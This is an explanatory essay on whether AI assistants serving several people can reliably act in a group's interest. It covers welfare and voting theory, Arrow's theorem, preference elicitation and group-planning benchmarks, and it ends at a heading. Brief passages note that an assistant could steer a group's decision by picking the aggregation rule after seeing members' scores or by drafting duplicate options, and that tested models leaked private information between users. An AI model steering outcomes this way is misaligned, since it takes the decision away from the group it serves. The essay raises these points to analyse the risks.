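# Can AI systems act reliably in a group's interest when they help set its shared goals?

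## What a group's interest is

A group assistant is an AI system that works for several people at once. It collects what they want, combines their wishes into a goal and recommends a plan, a purchase or an investment. Trustees, managing agents and treasurers have long done this kind of work, and families, cooperatives, companies and funds are beginning to hand parts of it to software. Whether the software can do it reliably in the group's interest depends partly on engineering and partly on what "the group's interest" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, and a plan that serves a group in one sense can fail it in another.

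Suppose five friends want to spend a long weekend together. Two want museums and one wants the beach. One has less money than the others and would rather not say so. The fifth is happy with any plan that lets her sleep until nine. They open a shared chat with an AI system and ask for an itinerary. This was a mainstream product for some months. OpenAI began a pilot of group chats in ChatGPT in late 2025, in four countries and with up to 20 users per chat, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025). OpenAI then released the feature worldwide, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* reported that the company wanted people to use it for planning and decision-making. OpenAI trained the model to reply at some points and stay quiet at others. The company has since wound the feature down, and nobody could start or join a new group chat from July 9, 2026, according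 to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

The friends' problem has outlasted the product. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace part of it to how language models are trained. Training conversations normally have a single user role, and the model learns to satisfy that one person's instructions. To test models on several people at once, the researchers had to put everyone's messages into that one role and label each message with its sender.

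Lawyers and economists would call each of the friends a principal, meaning a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American legal definition, under which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both consent to the arrangement. The friends' assistant has five principals, and none of them controls it alone. A preference is a member's ranking of the options, or a score for each. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one member. Preference and utility can differ, since a friend may rank the beach first and then have a miserable time there in the rain. Adding utilities assumes that one person's numbers mean the same as another's. For a group assistant, reliability means serving the group's interest across cases, including conflict, pressure and unfamiliar situations, and not only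 on average.

Suppose the nine members of a housing cooperative have 90,000 euros to spend on one of three plans: solar panels on the roof, a lift, or a bond fund, which lends money to governments or companies and pays out the interest. Each member scores each plan out of 10.

| Members | A: solar panels | B: lift | C: bond fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Three members | 0 | 10 | 6 |
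| Two members | 0 | 3 | 10 |

No plan is the first choice of a majority. The scores record preferences, but the table doesn't show whether they also measure utility on a common scale, where a 10 from one household represents as much good as a 10 from another.

### What every member prefers

The least contestable account of group interest rests on the Pareto condition, which holds that a group prefers one option to another if every member does. Applying it requires only members' rankings, so nobody has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. It is hard to see on whose behalf an assistant could violate the condition, because every member would get an option she likes less. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists this condition, also called unanimity, among the requirements that the economist Kenneth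 Arrow placed on any method of turning individual rankings into a collective one.

The Pareto account rules out none of the cooperative's plans, because for any two of them, some members prefer one and some prefer the other. An assistant could recommend the solar panels, which five of the nine members rate at zero, without breaching the condition. This limits the account's usefulness, since groups that agree on everything rarely need an assistant. In *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of travel planning for groups, 77.4% of the 650 tasks contain at least one clash between members' preferences, and the average task contains about seven and a half. The designers generated those clashes, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real families disagree, but a test of group planning needs some conflict.

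Unanimity works better as a minimum test of a group's interest than as a full definition. It can rule out a plan when everyone prefers a particular alternative, but it can't settle choices on which members disagree.

### The sum of members' welfare

Adding up utilities gets much further. On this account the group's interest is the largest total of good for its members, and its great attraction is that intensity counts. A member who can't leave her flat without a lift weighs more than a neighbour who would mildly like lower electricity bills, and every member still goes into the sum. It also produces an answer in almost every case, which is probably why engineers reach for it. Yang and colleagues formalise the multi-user assistant's task as choosing the action that maximises

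w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N

where U₁ is the utility of the first user, w₁ is the weight that user carries, and the choice is restricted to actions that respect rules about privacy and precedence.

The weights come from outside the formula. A cooperative with one vote per member would presumably set them equal. In one of Yang and colleagues' company scenarios, a chief executive's order to halt a project overrides an engineer's request to continue it. Members who disagree about the weights already disagree about the group's interest before anyone adds up the utilities. The researchers fix the weights and utilities in their tests. They say that they measure compliance with explicit policies and leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work.

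Even with agreed weights, a plan can have a high total utility while giving one member nothing. Cheng and colleagues therefore report two numbers for each itinerary. Group utility is the average of the members' utilities, less a penalty each time the party splits up. Group fairness is the lowest member's utility divided by the highest, times 100. Suppose one itinerary gives three friends utilities of 12, 12 and 0, and another gives them 7, 7 and 7, with no splitting in either. The first has the higher group utility, at 8 against 7, but its fairness score is 0, against 100 for the second. The third friend might reasonably doubt that the first itinerary is in the group's interest.

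Losses sometimes even out when a group makes many decisions together, which is one defence of treating the group's interest as the sum of its members' interests. This defence is weaker for a cooperative that spends 90,000 euros once, and it fails if the same people lose each time.

### The group as an agent in its own right

The cooperative has statutes, a bank loan and a history of resolutions, and it will still exist when all nine of its present members have moved away. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that some groups of this kind are agents themselves, with purposes and judgments that members' current opinions don't determine issue by issue. Christian List and Philip Pettit develop this view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). If the view is right, a group's interest can lie in its own ends, and the cooperative's assistant arguably has ten principals: the nine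 members and the cooperative itself.

The argument starts from a voting puzzle that Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Three trustees may adopt a plan only if it is affordable and the people it is for want it. They vote as follows.

| | Affordable? | Wanted? | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

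Each trustee has reasoned correctly. Yet a majority thinks the plan is affordable, a majority thinks people want it, and a majority refuses to adopt it, which contradicts the rule they all accept. This happens because the two trustees who think the plan is affordable are not the same two who think people want it, and only trustee 1 believes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the same pattern among three judges who must decide whether a contract forbade an act, whether the defendant committed it, and so whether the defendant is liable.

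The trustees can vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion from them, in which case they adopt the plan, or they can vote on the conclusion alone and reject it. Pettit points out that they could also restore consistency by keeping the rejection and overturning one of the premises, for example by declaring the plan unaffordable after all. An assistant that gathers opinions has to use one of these methods, possibly without anyone noticing. Its designer has chosen the premise-based procedure if the questionnaire asks about cost and demand separately and the software derives the decision, and the conclusion-based procedure if it asks only "are you in favour?"

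No cleverer software will remove the difficulty, because a theorem stands behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four conditions that a method of combining judgments might meet:

- it accepts any set of consistent and complete individual judgments;
- its output is also consistent and complete;
- the group's view on each proposition depends only on members' views on that proposition;
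- where all members agree on a proposition, the group agrees too.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that when the propositions are connected richly enough, as the trustees' three are, only a dictatorship, which copies the judgments of one fixed member, meets all four conditions. Any other method has to relax at least one. The premise-based procedure gives up the third, since the group's verdict on adoption now depends on votes about cost and demand. A group can also leave some questions open, or hope that its members' opinions line up along a single dimension.

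Pettit argues that groups with a purpose can't avoid the dilemma for long, because each new vote has to fit with earlier ones. His example is a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then considers in September whether to spend more on everything else. Separate majorities could approve all three, which would make the party a laughing stock. To stay credible, it must often follow its past commitments even when most members now favour a different answer. A group that keeps its judgments coherent over time and acts on them behaves as an agent does, and Pettit sees no good reason to deny that it is one. He grants that it is an odd agent, since it has no perception of its own and makes only yes-or-no judgments on a narrow range of matters.

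Unlike unanimity or the sum, this account explains why a group's past promises still hold. If the cooperative promised its bank last year that it would keep a reserve, this year's scores don't cancel that promise, and an assistant that looked only at the scores would miss it.

But Pettit also gives the example that counts most against treating the group's own reasoning as its interest. Three workers own a firm and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss of pay bearable. One worker doubts that the measure works, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss. Each premise therefore wins by two votes to one, and the premise-based procedure commits the firm to a sacrifice that all its owners reject. The result also violates the Pareto condition.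 It seems perverse to tell all three that they are mistaken about what is good for the firm, when the firm consists of them.

Trustees can manipulate the premise-based procedure too. Trustee 2 believes that the plan is affordable but unwanted. If she falsely answers "not affordable", affordability loses by two to one and the plan is rejected, as she wanted. Pettit's argument also leaves a gap between agency and interest, because it supports the claim that groups can have purposes but doesn't show that achieving those purposes is good for anyone. A cooperative could follow its statutes to the letter while its residents grew steadily worse off.

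### Whatever a fair procedure yields

On the last account, a group's interest is whatever outcome a fair procedure produces when members follow it honestly, rather than something the procedure discovers. People who can't agree on solar panels, and who would never agree on a theory of welfare, may still agree beforehand on how to decide, which gives the losers a reason to accept the result. Conitzer and colleagues want AI developers to combine conflicting human feedback by principled methods, which they expect to produce fairer systems and broader buy-in. The account also lets outsiders check an assistant's work by looking at whether it followed the procedure.

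The weakness of defining a group's interest as whatever a fair rule selects is that many rules look fair. Conitzer and colleagues construct 23 ballots over three options on which three well-known voting rules pick three different winners. If each rule is fair, each option counts as the group's interest, and the definition is of little use for choosing among them. The trustees have the same problem, since their two procedures both look fair but give opposite results.

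The natural fix is for the group to choose its rule in advance. This raises the question of who chose the rule and how, but in practice statutes or habit usually answer it, and they predate the dispute. The timing matters a good deal for AI systems because anyone who picks the rule after seeing the ballots can pick the winner. An assistant can do this if it selects a method for combining everyone's scores after it has collected them.

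None of the four accounts looks adequate alone, but it seems they can be combined. The group would reach its decision by a procedure it had fixed beforehand. Its standing commitments would limit the options, and unanimous objection would act as a veto. The total and the worst-off member's score would be shown beside the result. Other combinations are defensible, but an assistant's recommendation "in the group's interest" is hard to defend if its makers have never said which account they mean.

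### Reliability and averages

Even if a system serves a group well four times in five, the group may be wrong to trust it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into four parts that an average success rate doesn't show. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way. Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, defined narrowly, is how often the system breaks constraints and how much harm follows. The paper leaves safety out of the overall score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would look fine on average.

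Their measure of consistency in outcomes is very different from ordinary accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, one that succeeds in half scores 0, and one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum. Consistency is therefore worth having only alongside success. Sensitivity to rewording matters especially in groups, because members will phrase their wishes differently and the articulate ones shouldn't gain by it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, reports that this sensitivity still varies widely between models. After adding GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the team found clear jumps in accuracy and much smaller gains in reliability. On GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were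 no more reliable than their predecessors.

Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and the question of whether the system has the right values, and their tests don't cover disagreement between users. A group assistant needs to resist attacks, because members and outsiders have motives to manipulate it. It also needs the right values, because a system can be steady and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

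Yang and colleagues test this with invented employees whose requests either agree or conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the right instructions 86% of the time when requests agreed and 62% when they conflicted. Stronger models dropped less, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 94.2% to 86.8% and GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%. But rank and company policy determined the correct answer in these tests. Nobody in the cooperative outranks anyone else, so the figures probably overstate how well the same models would do with its nine members.

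### Four jobs, and how each goes wrong

Cheng and colleagues divide group planning into finding out preferences, settling conflicts and producing the plan. For a cooperative with money to invest, it helps to treat forecasting as a separate job, which makes four: learning preferences, combining them, forecasting and recommending a plan.

Learning means finding out what members want, know and can contribute. It fails when the table of scores is wrong. A member may have given the panels a zero because she wrongly believes they make roofs leak, or a quiet member's row may be a guess. When Yang and colleagues had models arrange meetings, Llama-3-70B often fixed a time before asking everyone when they were available, and in one conversation it announced a consensus after a participant had said the time didn't suit them. GLM-5.3, the best model at this task, succeeded in 85.2% of cases when participants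 disclosed everything and 75.0% when they disclosed only part.

Combining the scores produces a goal. The possible errors are those already described, such as neglecting a member, producing majorities that contradict each other, or letting the assistant pick the voting rule after it has seen the votes.

An assistant that is entirely faithful to its members can still seriously harm them if its forecasts are wrong. The case for the panels depends on electricity prices, the case for the lift on repair costs, and the case for the fund on interest rates. A member's 10 may be little more than a forecast she absorbed from the assistant. If that forecast is wrong, the error has already entered the table as a preference.

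When an assistant recommends something, it gives the group a definite proposal, which may not work. Cheng and colleagues ran each itinerary through nine checks on transport, lodging, timing and costs. For every model they tried, fewer than 12% of plans passed all nine. The standard is strict, since a plan fails if it misses one check, and the travellers were simulated, but a plan that relies on a train that doesn't run would fail for a real family too. Even a workable recommendation can favour the assistant's maker over the group, or be presented as a settled decision when members had asked for advice.

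Mistakes also accumulate from one job to the next. If each of the four jobs went right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would go right only about two times in three. Members would mostly see the final recommendation, which can look just as sound when the scores it is based on are wrong.

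## Learning what members want and what they can contribute

Each number in the cooperative's table may be a member's answer to a question or an estimate that software made from her past behaviour, and it may change once she learns more about the plans. The table also omits what members can contribute. Nine households can agree on a plan and still lack the money or labour to carry it out.

### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

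A stated preference is what a member reports when someone asks her. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices. An informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think about them. If she knows the facts and doesn't care who hears her answer, the three will usually match, so an assistant can just ask her.

Stated preferences mislead when people have reasons to withhold something. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2025) suggests that privacy is one reason why so few groups use software that recommends films, restaurants or holidays to them. One of its examples is physical condition, which matters for a touring holiday but people may not want to discuss in front of the others. A cooperative member with failing knees might rate the lift only 5 for the same reason. Members may also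 copy the ratings of a dominant neighbour, and the software will then find a consensus that doesn't exist. Some will misreport deliberately to get their way, which is mainly a problem for the rule that combines the answers.

Watching what people do avoids some of this. *AgentGR* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works from past choices without asking members anything. It reads descriptions of what each person and each group chose, has a language model write a profile of each member, identifies the likely leader and simulates the group's discussion. On two datasets it beat earlier systems by at least 9.74% on standard measures of how well a recommender predicts choices. Such predictions are useful to a company selling tickets, but predicting a group's choice is different from serving its members. If one member usually gets his way, a system that predicts accurately will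 favor him again. When the system draws on a group's history, it also keeps only the members whose tastes the language model rates as closely aligned with the group's. This reduces noise in the prediction, but in a cooperative it could exclude people with unusual needs.

Behaviour also reveals preferences only among the options that people had. Suppose a member on the fourth floor goes out only twice a week because of the stairs. A system that read the door log might conclude that she likes staying at home.

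Informed preferences look like the right target because they correct for mistakes, such as the member's false belief that solar panels make roofs leak, but nobody can observe them. An assistant can give her the facts and ask again, or it can guess what she would say, and guessing lets it replace her opinion with its own. Even giving her the facts involves choosing which ones. It seems best to use what members say after seeing the relevant facts as the working record, keep their earlier answers with it, and treat their behaviour only as a reason to ask further questions. If someone's score for the panels jumps from 0 to 8 after she reads the assistant's briefing, her neighbours should be able to ask what was in it.

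### Asking for what members haven't said

Members rarely volunteer everything that matters, and they form some preferences only when they see an option. *ACCORD* (2026) tests how assistants handle this in online shopping and travel booking, with one simulated user at a time. A user may have a fixed requirement that she hasn't mentioned, such as her shoe size. She may have a looser preference, and an assistant that misses it loses only part of the score. If she wants something unavailable, the assistant has to find out what she would accept instead. She may also form a preference only when the assistant shows her something. For example, a runner who had never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants one as soon as she sees a shoe that has it.

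The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The models handled unmentioned requirements reasonably well but did worst with unavailable options and newly formed preferences. Making them reason explicitly, at every step, about whether to ask or act didn't improve the results. Since direct questions can't uncover a preference that hasn't formed, an assistant has to show people concrete options.

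But whoever selects the options influences which preferences form. Members will probably develop views about running costs if the assistant begins with the lift's annual service charge, and about access if it begins with a neighbour carrying a pram upstairs. Neither opening is dishonest. The cooperative could reduce the effect by giving everyone the same page of facts on all three plans and varying the order.

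The form of the question also matters. In their travel test, Cheng and colleagues instruct the assistant to ask about particular fields, such as a budget cap or places to avoid, and ban vague questions like "Anything else to add?" This makes sense in a simulation where every preference is recorded in a field. In a real cooperative, the vague question may be the only way to learn something the form doesn't cover, such as a member's plan to move away in the spring. Anyone compiling an investor's profile, or interviewing a member in order to speak for her later, must also choose between open and closed questions.

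Members should answer more frankly when the assistant questions them privately, provided it can keep their answers confidential. Yang and colleagues give each user a separate session with the assistant, which then decides what to write in a space everyone can see. They tested 26 models and report that privacy violations increased as conversations went on. Explanations can also reveal private information. Lubos and colleagues suggest describing the preferences of the group as a whole so that no individual stands out, though they accept that this makes the explanation less clear. It may not work in a building with nine households, where everyone would know who "one member has difficulty with stairs" refers to.

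### What members can contribute

Capabilities determine which goals a group can pursue at all. They include money, working time, skills and equipment. For resources that members can pool, a plan is feasible if, for each resource,

amount the plan needs ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

where c₁ is what the first member can contribute, and so on up to the Nth.

Suppose the lift (plan B) fits the 90,000-euro budget only if members do 60 hours of the work themselves. Together they offer 45, so plan B is ruled out. The four members who gave the solar panels (plan A) a 10 prefer them to the bond fund (plan C), but the other five prefer the fund, so plan C wins by five to four. Before the shortfall came to light, the lift would have won a straight vote against either rival, by five to four against the panels and by seven to two against the fund. The 15-hour shortfall therefore changed what the group should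 do, even though members' preferences stayed the same.

The 45 hours need as much scrutiny as the scores, because they are also members' answers to a question and may depend on what members knew when they answered. Members may offer 45 hours in total when asked "How many hours could you spare this year?" but 60 when asked "The lift is 15 hours short, could anyone do more?", since the gap is only an hour and forty minutes per member. A member who dislikes the lift could also block it by offering no hours. The formula adds everyone's hours together, but five hours from an electrician can't replace five hours from someone to carry plasterboard. Some capabilities can't be added at all. In Yang and colleagues' meeting task, a time slot fails if one required person can't attend, even if everyone else is free.

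If the assistant asked about labour first and discarded plan B before anyone scored it, members would never learn that seven of them preferred the lift to the fund, and nobody would think of hiring a builder for the last 15 hours. It is safer to collect preferences over every serious option first, then mark the infeasible ones and say what is missing and by how much. *ACCORD* has the assistant negotiate a fallback in this situation, and this was hard for the models even with a single user.

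### A test on simulated travellers

GroupTravelBench, which Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, tests much of this at once. Its tasks involve parties of two to six people, from couples to three-generation families, on trips of two to seven days within China. Each traveller has about 23 preferences, which a language model generated from anonymised profiles of real users. An itinerary earns 2 points for including something a traveller insists on and 1 for something she would like. It loses 2 points for including something she refuses and 1 for something she would rather avoid, but it loses no points for leaving out something she wants.

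The test uses three tables for each traveller. The first holds her real preferences and is hidden from the assistant. The assistant fills in the second with what it believes she wants. The third starts as a copy of the first and changes whenever she agrees to a compromise, such as taking the train instead of flying. The assistant isn't told about these changes and has to infer them from her replies.

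Another language model plays the travellers. Each traveller starts by stating one to three preferences and reveals more only when the assistant asks or when a proposal goes against one of their strong preferences. Some travellers never compromise on a strong preference, and the others will compromise at most twice. The assistant can split the group for an afternoon, for a small points penalty.

The test also scores how much the assistant learned, and its measure of group utility takes off more points the more subgroups a split creates:

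- preferences recovered = 100 × (items the assistant identified) / (items in the post-compromise tables)
- group utility = (1/N) × [Σ uᵢ − Σ (Kₑ − 1)]

Here N is the number of travellers, uᵢ is the points that traveller i receives under her post-compromise table, and Kₑ is the number of subgroups at split e. Suppose four travellers would score 10, 10, 4 and 4 if they stayed together. Group utility is 7, and fairness, the lowest score as a percentage of the highest, is 40. If splitting into two subgroups for one afternoon raises the last two scores to 6, group utility rises to (32 − 1)/4 = 7.75 and fairness to 60, so the split is worth the 1-point penalty. Fairness should be read alongside group utility, because a bad trip that gives everyone 1 point has a fairness of 100.

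The scoring treats limits on what people can do as if they were preferences. Going over a traveller's budget subtracts 2 points, and including one sight she insists on seeing can make up for that, even though a real traveller who can't pay for the trip wouldn't go.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine models, and these four did best on at least one measure or are otherwise informative:

| Model | Preferences recovered | Group utility | Group fairness | Valid plans | Conduct of the conversation |
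|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 10.47 | 54.2 | 8% | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 7.21 | 48.1 | 1% | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.66 | 52.1 | 7% | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.63 | 44.9 | 12% | 62.2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered 64% of preferences, and no other model recovered more than 31%. Even these figures are generous, because the measure doesn't penalise preferences that the assistant made up. Every model scored below 55 on fairness.

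GPT-5.1's results are the most worrying for anyone who judges an assistant by talking to it. A second language model, acting as judge, gave it 85.2 out of 100 for how it conducted the conversation, but only 1% of its plans passed all nine validity checks. The two figures measure different things because the researchers told the judge to ignore whatever the automatic checks covered. Human raters broadly agreed with the judge in a sample of 100 conversations. GPT-5.1 talked for more rounds per task than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (8.9 compared with 7.3) but learned less than half as much. The setup may have put GPT-5.1 at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran it without extended reasoning and most of the other models with it.

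I would put less weight on the validity figures than on the recovery figures.

The most common fault by far was leaving out a journey within a city, such as the taxi between a museum and lunch. Ordinary software could probably catch many of these bookkeeping errors. An undiscovered preference is harder to repair because the finished plan shows no sign of it. Undiscovered preferences may also explain why the models negotiated so little, since an assistant can't settle a conflict it hasn't noticed. On average across four of the models, about two-thirds of tasks ended without a successful compromise.

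The models did worse with larger groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered 76% of preferences with two travellers and 57% with six, while fairness across the models fell from about 75 to about 35. Some of the decline comes from how the test is built. Larger parties tend to take longer trips through more cities, so there is more to ask about. The fairness measure divides the lowest score by the highest, which also tends to give a smaller number when there are more scores. Even so, these results give no reason to expect a group of nine to be easier than a group of six.

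The simulated travellers are harder for the assistant to work with than real ones in some ways and easier in others. Real people volunteer information, which would help the assistant, and the simulated ones don't. But the simulated travellers know exactly what they want, quote their preferences word for word and signal the strength of each by a consistent tone of voice. They don't lie, feel embarrassed or change their minds because of how someone phrased a question, and they can't persuade one another. They also never see a draft plan that they could correct. So the test barely covers half-formed preferences and social pressure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also have had an advantage, since a smaller model from the same family played the travellers.

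Nobody appears to have published GroupTravelBench scores for newer models by early October 2026. Current systems may well do better, particularly on validity.

### Learning several people's goals from their behaviour

*AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant act together to maximise a shared reward. The assistant can't observe the goal that determines the reward, so it has to infer the goal from the person's actions. Earlier experiments allowed around ten or fewer possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

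It is hard for an assistant to learn from even one cooperative person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game repeated many times, in which the person knows the state of the world and the assistant sees only her actions. Over a long run, the paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of what the best joint plan would have earned in hindsight. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

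*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people, each with a private reward. The assistant watches them act and tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, usually the sum. In the original game the assistant and the person shared a goal, but here the assistant pursues the combined reward while each person pursues her own.

Even when everyone is honest, members' choices may not show how strongly they care. Suppose three members take turns setting their building's boiler to an early or a late schedule. Two slightly prefer early heat, which they each value at 0.55, against 0.45 for late. The third works nights and values early heat at 0 and late heat at 1. Each always picks her favourite, so the assistant sees two votes for early and one for late, although late heat is worth more to the group, at 1.90 in total against 1.10.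 Watching for another year wouldn't help, because the choices would stay the same. Knowing the favourite is enough when there is only one person, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, an assistant that knows only their favourites can incur a loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

People who choose less consistently are easier to learn from. The paper models such a person as picking option a with a probability proportional to e^(βR(a)), where R(a) is her reward from it and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. With β at 5, the two mild members would choose early heat about 62% of the time, and the night worker would choose late heat about 99% of the time. The assistant could infer from these frequencies how strongly each member prefers one option, but only if it knew each person's β. Otherwise it couldn't tell a member who hardly cares which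 option wins from one who presses buttons carelessly, and it would again face the old problem of comparing utilities between people.

The paper's remedy gives members a reason to reveal more than their favourite option. In outline, the assistant hands control to one person at a time and carries out her choice only if she hasn't made it before, so she has to move on to her next preference. The assistant can use the resulting rankings to get within a bounded factor of the best total. This guarantee weakens as the number of options, M, grows, because the factor rises roughly as √(M log M).

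Members who know that the assistant is learning from them may also misrepresent what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), proposes that the assistant learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. If rewards are whole numbers up to M, people never gain by pretending when they weigh the direct results of their own actions more than M times as heavily as what the assistant does later. Weaker consequences reduce the incentive to pretend but don't remove it. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when a person's own action counts as much as the assistant's.

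These results come from simple games and suit decisions that recur, like heating schedules or laundry slots. The cooperative will spend its 90,000 euros only once, and it can't install a lift for a trial week to see who uses it. Pledges of labour come closest to a consequential action, since a member who commits ten hours to the lift gives up ten hours. But her pledge also depends on how much time and strength she has. A member who can't manage the stairs may want the lift more than anyone and be unable to offer an hour of building work. Fickinger and colleagues see a similar problem with letting people pay to show how much they care, because willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when some have more money than others.

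## Combining preferences into one goal

Suppose the cooperative's nine members have scored the three plans honestly and with knowledge of the facts, and have found the missing hours of labour, so all three plans are feasible. The assistant still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns members' preferences into one choice or ranking for the group. With these scores, any of the three plans can win, depending on the rule.

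### Six rules and three winners

| Rule | What it counts | A: solar panels | B: lift | C: bond fund | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Condorcet comparison | Rivals beaten in a straight majority vote | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Borda count | 2 points per first place, 1 per second place | 8 | 12 | 7 | B |
| Utilitarian sum | All scores added together | 40 | 56 | 54 | B |
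| Nash product | All scores multiplied together | 0 | 5,625,000 | 5,529,600 | B |
| Maximin | The lowest score | 0 | 3 | 4 | C |

Plurality is the most familiar of these rules and the hardest to defend here. It picks the panels on four votes out of nine, although they would lose a head-to-head vote against either rival by five to four. A Condorcet comparison matches every pair of options head-to-head and picks the one that beats all the others. The lift beats both rivals, as it did before the labour shortfall came to light. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each member's ranking. This favours options that many people find acceptable, such as the lift, which no member ranks last.

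The other three rules need scores. The utilitarian sum adds them up, and the lift wins by only two points. Maximin picks the plan whose worst-off member does best. The fund wins because its lowest score is 4 and the lift's is 3. It would still win if the seven members outside the fund's camp all gave the lift a 10, so maximin can give up large gains for seven people to raise the lowest score by one point.

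The Nash product, which multiplies the scores, is a compromise between adding them and looking only at the lowest. It is 5⁴ × 10³ × 3² for the lift and 4⁴ × 6³ × 10² for the fund, a difference of less than 2%. Raising a score from 3 to 4 increases the product by a third, while raising one from 9 to 10 increases it by a ninth, so raising low scores matters more. If one member doubles all her scores, every plan's product doubles and the order stays the same, so the rule works even if one member's points are worth more than another's. But her zero has to have a clear meaning, because a single zero makes a plan's product zero however much the others like it.

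The lift wins under four of the six rules, which is mildly reassuring, but someone could change that count by choosing a different list of rules.

### Arrow's theorem

No rule on the list is obviously right, and one might hope that somebody will invent a better one. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed how little room there is. The conditions he placed on a rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* and Conitzer and colleagues give them, come to these five:

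- it accepts any rankings that members might submit;
- it returns a ranking of all the options, without cycles;
- if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's order of any two options depends only on how members order those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives;
- no one member's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* notes that the theorem needs at least three options. With only two, majority voting meets every condition. The result about the three trustees' judgments is closely related to Arrow's theorem.

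Majority voting over three options fails because it can go round in a circle. Suppose three households rank the plans like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | Panels | Lift | Fund |
| Household 2 | Lift | Fund | Panels |
| Household 3 | Fund | Panels | Lift |

Two of the three households prefer the panels to the lift, two prefer the lift to the fund, and two prefer the fund to the panels. These preferences form a cycle, so whatever the assistant recommends, two households will prefer the same alternative. Conitzer and colleagues' example of 23 ballots, on which three voting rules pick three different winners, also contains a cycle, with majorities of 12 to 11, 13 to 10 and 15 to 8. Ranked pairs, one of those three rules, breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, and the Schulze method also overrides weak majorities.

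Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. Suppose the cooperative's four panel supporters move the fund up to second place and the three lift supporters move it down to last. The lift led the panels by 12 points to 8 before these changes, and now the panels lead by 11 to 8, even though no member has changed which of the two she prefers.

Whoever writes the list of options has some power over the result. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a vote between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, in which 52% prefer the Chinese one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48%. Under Borda count, duplicates can help an option instead. If the cooperative's assistant lists the panels three times, once for each supplier, and everyone ranks the suppliers in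 the same order, the first supplier's panels beat the lift by 26 points to 22. So a cooperative that fixes its voting rule in advance but lets the assistant draft the options still leaves part of the decision to the assistant.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but the cooperative has scores. Adding scores always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, gives nobody dictatorial power and compares two plans using only the scores for those two. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds for scores if each member's scale has its own zero and unit and the group's ranking can't depend on either. Adding scores avoids this result only by treating a point from one household as equal to a point from another.

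Groups also avoid the theorem's result when their members' preferences follow a certain pattern. The cooperative's plans can be arranged in a line, with the panels at one end, the lift in the middle and the fund at the other end. Every member likes the plans less the further they are from her favourite in either direction, as often happens when people differ along one dimension. With preferences like these and an odd number of voters, majority voting can't produce a cycle. The cooperative is therefore an easier case than the general one the theorem covers, although the assistant can't know this until it has seen the rankings.

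### Harsanyi's theorem

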